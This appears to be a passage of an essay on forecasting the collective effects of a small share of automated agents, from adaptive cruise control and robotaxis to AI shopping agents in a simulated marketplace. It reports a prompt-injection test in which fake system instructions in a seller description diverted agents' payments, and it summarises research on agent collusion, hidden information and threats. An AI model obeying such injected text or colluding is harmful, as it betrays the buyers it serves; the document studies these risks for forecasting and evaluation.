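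Because the cars were identical, they were also quicker to correct. Within days, Waymo was sending the whole fleet an update with information about regional outages, so that the cars would cross junctions with dark signals more decisively. Nobody could retrain 1,000 human drivers that fast. But a faulty update would spread just as quickly, and even with a fix for dark signals, the cars would still depend on a limited number of remote staff. At the hearing, Waymo's representatives would not say how many staff the company had added to handle surges.

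### What share mattered, and could people avoid the agents?

| System | Share that mattered | Gradual or sudden | Could others avoid the agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour game | 15%, in the best-connected positions | Unknown, since every bot session had three bots | No, the links were fixed |
| Petrol stations | All stations in a small local market | Sudden with the last adopter, after about a year | Only by buying fuel elsewhere |
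| Naming game, people | About 25% | Sudden | No, pairing was random |
| Naming game, language models | 2 to 67% | Sudden | No, pairing was random |
| Driverless taxis | Probably a very small share of traffic | Sudden once requests outran staff | Often, but not always for emergency vehicles |

No single percentage carries over from one system to another, partly because "share" means something different in each. At the petrol stations, a national share of 20% could include postcodes where the share was 100%, and the effect depended on the share within the postcode. A robotaxi that blocks a junction is a tiny share of the city's traffic, but it is the only thing holding up the ambulance behind it. On a motorway, automated cars that all keep to one lane make up a larger share of that lane than of the traffic as a whole.

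Traffic waves respond more gradually than most of these systems as the automated share rises. In the earlier arithmetic, half the critical share of smoothing cars removed almost nine-tenths of a wave's growth over a line of 90 drivers. In the naming game, a minority at more than four-fifths of the tipping point converted almost nobody, and automating one of two petrol stations had no detectable effect on margins. Finding no effect at a low share is therefore fairly good evidence about what a larger share of smoothing cars would do, but very weak evidence about larger shares in conventions or prices.

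The experiments probably overstate what a minority could do where people can choose whom they deal with. Centola and colleagues connected everyone in a group to everyone else, so nobody could avoid the confederates. If the other players had met each confederate only half as often as they met one another, confederates would have had to make up 40% of the group to account for 25% of those players' meetings. Drivers on a motorway can similarly avoid an automated car by overtaking it.

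## Forecasting the effects of a partial AI deployment

Researchers began forecasting the effect of automated cars before the public could buy one. Korbmacher and colleagues trace the first simulations to a project reported in 1991, which estimated that traffic flow would improve by 13% if 40% of cars had ACC with a one-second time gap. Carmakers began selling ACC in 1995, so researchers can now compare those forecasts with the cars that were sold.

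### What the early traffic simulations assumed

Some forecasts were very optimistic. Treiber and Helbing simulated part of a German motorway in *Microsimulations of Freeway Traffic Including Control Measures* and found that driver assistance in 20% of vehicles removed congestion almost completely. In 2006, Kesting, Treiber and colleagues simulated a rush hour on a single lane with an on-ramp in *Jam-avoiding adaptive cruise control (ACC) and its impact on traffic dynamics*. Total delay fell by half with 10% ACC cars, and no jam formed with 30%. According to a summary by Zheng and colleagues, a 2008 paper by Kesting and others put the share needed to eliminate congestion at 25% and found significantly shorter travel times at only 5%.

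Other studies predicted little or no benefit. In simulations from 2001 and 2002, covered in Zheng and colleagues' review, ACC had a small effect on capacity even in the most favourable conditions, and reduced it once more than 60% of cars used it. A 2012 study found that ACC was unlikely to change capacity much at any share. In *Control of Spatial-Temporal Congested Traffic Patterns at Highway Bottlenecks*, a 35% share of ACC cars removed nearly all the moving jams, but the queue at the bottleneck remained and travel times rose, because fewer cars an hour got through as the share grew. Kesting and colleagues themselves wrote that there was "no clarity up to now about the sign of the effect".

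Much of the disagreement came from what each team assumed about the cars. Kesting and colleagues used the same model for human drivers and ACC cars, but to prevent jams they gave the ACC cars a shorter time gap, twice the acceleration and gentler braking. The table compares these settings with the cars researchers later tested. The last row gives each car's score on the general stability condition from Korbmacher and colleagues at 50 mph (80 km/h), ignoring delay. A line of cars needs a score of at least 2 to be stable.

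| | People in the simulation | ACC in the simulation | Commercial ACC as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap | 1.5 s | 1.0 s | 0.5 to 1.1 s (shortest setting), 1.7 to 2.1 s (longest) |
| Response delay | None | None | About 1 to 1.5 s |
| Stability score | 2.1 | 3.9 | 0.3 to 0.9 |

The assumed time gap was about right for a driver who picks the shortest setting, but the assumed response was badly wrong. Kesting and colleagues left out human reaction times, arguing that people roughly make up for the delay by looking several cars ahead. Commercial ACC turned out to respond with a delay and without looking several cars ahead.

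The measured delay comes from *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control* (Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues, 2021), which reports a 2019 test of ten ACC cars driven in a line on Hungarian test tracks. Korbmacher and colleagues count this test as evidence of instability, but the result depended on the gap setting. From the second car to the last, a disturbance more than doubled at the shortest gap, stayed about the same at the medium gap and shrank by almost half at the longest.

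Ciuffo and colleagues also had people drive the same cars, a comparison most ACC tests leave out. When people drove on a hilly track, the cars behind the leader needed 11 to 17% more energy at the wheels than the leader did. With ACC, they needed 24 to 29% more at the shortest gap and 2 to 22% more at the longest. When one or two cars in the middle of a short-gap line switched to the longest gap, the line's total energy use fell by 6 to 10%. The optimists were therefore right that a few cars with suitable settings can help the rest, but the helpful setting in this test was a long gap, whereas Kesting and colleagues had assumed a short one.

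The choice of gap also affects delays. According to Kesting and colleagues' approximate formula, giving 10% of cars the study's settings raised capacity by about 5%. The simulated road was only slightly over capacity, so this small gain halved the total delay. The same formula implies that giving 10% of cars an ordinary response and a two-second gap would cut capacity by 2 to 3% and lengthen the queue.

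Strictly speaking, nobody has refuted the 2006 forecast, because it was about cars with jam-avoiding settings and the cars on sale behaved differently. The public could easily miss that condition. Physics World's *Cruise control avoids jams* opened by saying that ACC "could help ease traffic congestion", and its headline does not indicate that the result depended on special settings. Carmakers also had no duty to use those settings. Ciuffo and colleagues explain that regulators treat ACC as a comfort feature, so there were no legal requirements for putting it on the market. A forecaster should therefore find out who will choose an agent's settings, and what they gain from the choice, before working out what the best settings could achieve.

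### A procedure, and how each step fails

The traffic research suggests eight steps for forecasting the effect of a small share of automated agents.

1. Name the collective pattern and measure it without the agents. "Congestion" is too vague, since smoothing cars may remove waves and leave the queue at a bottleneck untouched. If the baseline is missing or too short, people will still be arguing after the deployment about what would have happened anyway, as they are about the Nashville test.

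2. Find out whether the system is near a point where its behaviour changes abruptly. A trial in quiet conditions can show no effect from agents that would matter a great deal at a busy time. Similar days with very different outcomes are a warning sign, and so are small disturbances that take unusually long to die away.

3. Measure how the agents respond to others, using the product people will actually have and the settings they will actually choose. Good performance alone proves little. On the Hungarian track, a change of slope barely affected the lead car, which was holding about 30 km/h on ordinary cruise control. Behind it, in a line of short-gap ACC cars, the first car slowed to 26 km/h and the last to almost 10. The sign of a mistake here is a group that behaves worse than tests of single agents predicted. The people whom the agents replace need the same test.

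4. Estimate the effect at several shares. A straight line drawn through one result can be wrong even about the direction. In a simulation that Zheng and colleagues cite, giving radio-linked ACC cars their own lane made traffic worse until they made up 40% of vehicles. If each extra percentage point of agents has a larger or smaller effect than the last, the forecaster needs a curve.

5. Look for failures that all the agents share, like the wait for remote staff that stranded the robotaxis. It helps to count suppliers, models and support centres as well as agents. Failures that bunch together in time are the warning sign.

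6. Allow for reactions from rivals, owners and bystanders. As in traffic, the sign to watch for is an effect that drifts while the share and the software stay the same.

7. Test in stages, each with a larger share or more open conditions, and switch the agents off again at every stage. If the old pattern doesn't return, then the agents have changed the people, and comparing "on" periods with "off" periods will understate their effect.

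8. Write down in advance which result would show that the forecast was wrong, including the measure, the date and the size of the effect. A forecast should also state what it assumes about the agents, so that somebody can check the assumption when the product goes on sale. If supporters can explain every possible outcome afterwards, the forecast never said anything definite.

### An example: one online buyer in ten

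Suppose one in ten buyers in an online marketplace starts using an AI agent, meaning software built on a language model that searches, questions sellers and pays on the buyer's behalf. A forecaster wants to predict how sales will divide between sellers who answer quickly and those who answer slowly.

In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, measured how such agents behave in a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents shopped for customers and 300 represented restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. A purchase was worth twice the average price of the items if it included everything the customer wanted, and nothing otherwise. The customer's benefit was this value minus the price paid.

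When the search tool gave the agents the three best matches, the best models came close to the highest possible benefit. They did worse with ordinary keyword search. The total benefit also fell as the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

The agents also strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time and hardly ever taking the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed, although in their mildest case (GPT-4.1 choosing contractors) it was 60% against 13%, or 4.5-fold. In a companion test of list position, the three businesses were identical. If the three offers here were identical too, taking the first did not leave the customer worse off, and the test does not show that agents would pass over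 a clearly better later offer. The losses with long lists suggest that they sometimes do. Bansal and colleagues suspect that long lists bring in poor early offers, which the agents then accept.

#### The direct effect and the feedback

In a hypothetical market, three sellers of similar goods each have a third of the sales. If agents make 10% of purchases and give the fastest seller 60 to 100% of them, while people keep dividing theirs evenly, that seller's share rises from 33% to between 36 and 40%. It cannot go higher, because the agents directly control only 10% of purchases. Anyone forecasting a larger rise has to explain how people's behaviour will change.

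A best-seller ranking is one way that could happen. Suppose that some people follow the ranking and so buy from each seller in proportion to its recent sales, while the rest divide their purchases evenly. The agents' purchases push the fastest seller up the ranking, which brings it more human buyers, which pushes it up further. Sales settle where

fastest seller's share = agents × p + people × (f × fastest seller's share + (1 − f) / 3)

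Here "agents" and "people" stand for each group's share of purchases, p is the proportion of agents that pick the fastest seller, and f is the proportion of people who follow the ranking. Each range in the table runs from the value at p = 60% to the value at p = 100%.

| Purchases made by agents | No one follows the ranking | Half of people follow it | Four-fifths follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
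| 1% | 34% | 34–35% | 35–37% |
| 10% | 36–40% | 38–45% | 43–57% |
| 30% | 41–53% | 46–64% | 52–79% |

If everybody followed the ranking, the fastest seller would eventually get 60 to 100% of all sales no matter how few agents there were, though with very few agents this would take a long time. People's habit of copying one another matters here in much the same way as the human gain does in traffic. A marketplace could measure this habit before any agents arrive by shuffling the ranking for a random sample of buyers.

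#### Enquiries, prices and attacks

Agents can send most of the messages even if only 10% of buyers use them. Most models in the simulation contacted only a few businesses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every one on its list. If 900 people each message two sellers and 100 agents each message three, the agents send 14% of the messages. If each agent messages 100 sellers instead, the agents send 85%, and the total is nearly six times as large. Sellers who answer by hand would fall behind, and human buyers would wait longer for replies.

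Buying agents could push prices up or down. Suppose that a seller who raises prices by 1% loses 5% of its human buyers. The standard formula then puts the most profitable price at 1.25 times cost. If agents make up 10% of buyers and ignore price differences, the average loss falls to 4.5% and the most profitable price rises by about 3%. If the agents are instead twice as sensitive to price as people are, it falls by about 2%. These figures assume that sellers charge everyone the same, but a seller who can recognise an agent might charge it more.

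A forecast should check whether a deliberate attack could make many agents fail in the same way. Bansal and colleagues tested prompt injection by adding text posing as system instructions to a business's description. With GPT-4o and two smaller open models, this often diverted every payment to that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. If agents made 10% of a marketplace's purchases and all used one vulnerable model, a single attack could divert 10% of the marketplace's sales and everything bought by the people relying on those agents.

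#### The range, and what would narrow it

| Outcome when agents make 10% of purchases | Illustrative range | What the simulation measured | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest of three sellers' share of sales | 36–57% | How often agents take the first offer | How strongly people favour fast sellers and follow rankings |
| Agents' share of enquiries | 14–85% | How many businesses each model contacts | Which models people use, and any limits on messages |
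| Change in prices | −2 to +3% | Nothing directly | How much price differences sway agents, and how sellers respond |
| Sales that one attack could divert | 0–10% | How often each model gives in | How many agents share a model |

Even the measured inputs need updating, since all the models are over a year old. The simulated market also had no human buyers, and neither its agents nor its sellers learned from experience. Bansal and colleagues list mixed markets of people and agents as future work. The ranges are therefore a guide to what to measure next. The widest range depends on how many sellers each agent contacts, which a marketplace can count quickly.

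An ordinary trial that gives agents to randomly chosen buyers would miss much of the effect. Buyers with and without agents would deal with the same sellers, so a price rise or a slow reply caused by the agents would affect both groups and not show up in the comparison. The marketplace should instead allow agents in randomly chosen product categories and compare total sales, prices and waiting times across categories. It could start with a small share of purchases and run each stage long enough for sellers to adjust.

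Under this forecast, the fastest seller should gain between 2.7 and 24 percentage points at a 10% share. A gain clearly below that range would suggest that current agents do compare offers, or that sellers have all become equally fast. A gain above it would mean that the feedback is stronger than the values in the table, or that slow sellers are leaving. If speed does matter most, the marketplace could hold offers until several have arrived and then show them together in random order.

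### Does the reasoning carry over from cars to AI?

The argument for using the traffic research in this way has four premises:

1. Some patterns in human systems arise from how members respond to one another.
2. AI agents respond differently from the people they replace.
3. Forecasters can measure those responses before the agents become common.
4. The responses, and the links between members, stay the same for long enough to calculate with.

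If all four hold, forecasters can calculate what a small share of AI agents will do to a system, much as traffic researchers do for cars.

There is good evidence from traffic, prices and conventions that mutual responses can produce patterns. But many effects of AI don't arise from mutual responses. If a tenth of a company's staff use AI to write routine letters, the total effect may be little more than the sum of the time they each save. In that case, the procedure would add nothing to multiplying the average time saved by the number of users.

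The effect of automated agents also depends on how people respond to them. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026) describes a 2019 experiment in which people repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with a partner. Some partners were bots, and the researchers sometimes lied to participants about whether their partner was one. Bots elicited more cooperation than human partners did, but this advantage disappeared when participants learned that they were dealing with a bot. The same software could therefore have different effects in two countries if only one of them required bots to be labelled.

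A car's behavior is much easier to measure than a language-model agent's, because the car's gain sums up the response that matters. An agent can take in any text and respond in many ways, so no set of tests covers everything it might do. Forecasters can still measure the one response that produces the pattern, as Bansal and colleagues did for first offers, but some other response may matter more. For example, a test limited to prices and delivery times would not have revealed the agents' weakness to fake instructions.

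The last premise is the weakest. Cars' gains multiply because the cars follow in a fixed order and a driver in a single lane cannot ignore the car ahead, but buyers and sellers can change partners at any time. Links between people can also disappear as their views change. *Control of multi-agent systems* (Piccoli, 2023) reviews a well-known model of opinions in which people are influenced only by those whose views are already close to their own. In that model, an agent whose view is far from everyone else's has no effect, however many copies of it are added.

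AI agents also learn, communicate with one another and receive updates. An update can change every copy's response at once, so a measurement applies only to the version tested. Learning can make a forecast wrong more slowly, as with the petrol stations whose margins took about a year to rise. Agents that communicate could coordinate in ways that no test of a single agent would show. People, meanwhile, may not return to their old habits when the agents are removed. In a 2023 experiment that Yasseri and colleagues describe, pairs of people remotely drove robotic vehicles and had to give way to each other. Braking and steering assistance affected how willing they were to return a favour, and the researchers tracked this both during the assistance and after switching it off. Traffic researchers can switch a controller off and watch the wave come back, but an equally clean comparison may be impossible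 with people, because they remember their earlier interactions.

A common reply is that the method used for traffic may carry over to other systems even though the numbers don't. The finding that 5% of cars calmed traffic on a ring is no reason to expect 5% of AI agents to calm a market, but a forecaster can still identify who responds to whom, measure the responses and work out how they build up. Piccoli's review gives this some support, since it treats traffic, crowds, animal groups and opinions with related mathematics and looks for ways to steer each of them through a few members. Piccoli also warns that assumptions borrowed from physics, such as treating all members as interchangeable, may fail for agents that make their own decisions. The large real-world test in the review is the one on I-24, so its support for using the method outside traffic is mostly theoretical.

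Traffic researchers, however, could make sharp predictions because they had an equation for each car. Without comparable equations, the procedure risks becoming a list of sensible precautions. The marketplace example falls somewhere in between. It could not predict whether prices would rise or fall, but it put an upper limit on the direct effect and showed that a larger effect would require a particular kind of feedback. This seems typical of what the method currently offers for AI. It can rule out some forecasts and identify what to measure next, but it rarely gives a single reliable figure.

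### What researchers on multi-agent risk want measured

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, reach a similar view from the study of AI safety. They criticize developers for building and testing AI systems in isolation, although the systems will soon interact. They describe three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal get in each other's way. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate when they should. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, for example between sellers who ought to compete.

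They also list seven factors that make such failures more likely, and several match problems in the traffic research. Network effects mean that small changes in the agents or their connections can transform the behaviour of the whole group, and that near-identical agents can fail together. Destabilising dynamics are the feedback loops and sudden shifts that arise when agents adapt to one another. Other factors have no real counterpart in a line of cars. Agents may hide information, make threats or be unable to make promises that others trust, and a group may acquire abilities or goals that none of its members has.

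Among other things, Hammond and colleagues recommend measuring how well models cooperate, what biases they have, and whether dangerous abilities such as manipulation appear or grow when agents work together. They also want open-ended simulations and studies of how well simulations match real deployments. The history of adaptive cruise control (ACC) is a strong reason to do those comparison studies.

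The taxonomy by Hammond and colleagues lists what can go wrong but not how often, so a forecaster cannot take a base rate from their work. They present better evaluation as the way to learn how likely and how severe the risks are. Most of their report also concerns agents interacting with other agents, but when only a tenth of buyers use an agent, most interactions still involve people.

Researchers who study human-machine societies pay more attention to those people. Tsvetkova and colleagues, in *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), treat humans and machines as one social system, whose outcomes cannot necessarily be deduced from individual behaviour. They want researchers to study people, machines and all their interactions at the same time. They also ask regulators to plan for diversity among machines. In the marketplace, that would mean checking how many different models the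 agents run on, since an attack that works on one may fail on another.

Yasseri and colleagues also recommend that experiments vary what the partner is separately from what participants believe it is, to distinguish the effect of an agent's behaviour from the effect of its label. They recommend following the same people over many rounds to see whether they adapt, and whether the change lasts after the agent has gone. For the marketplace, this would mean telling only some sellers which buyers are agents, and continuing to record prices and reply times for several months after the agents leave.
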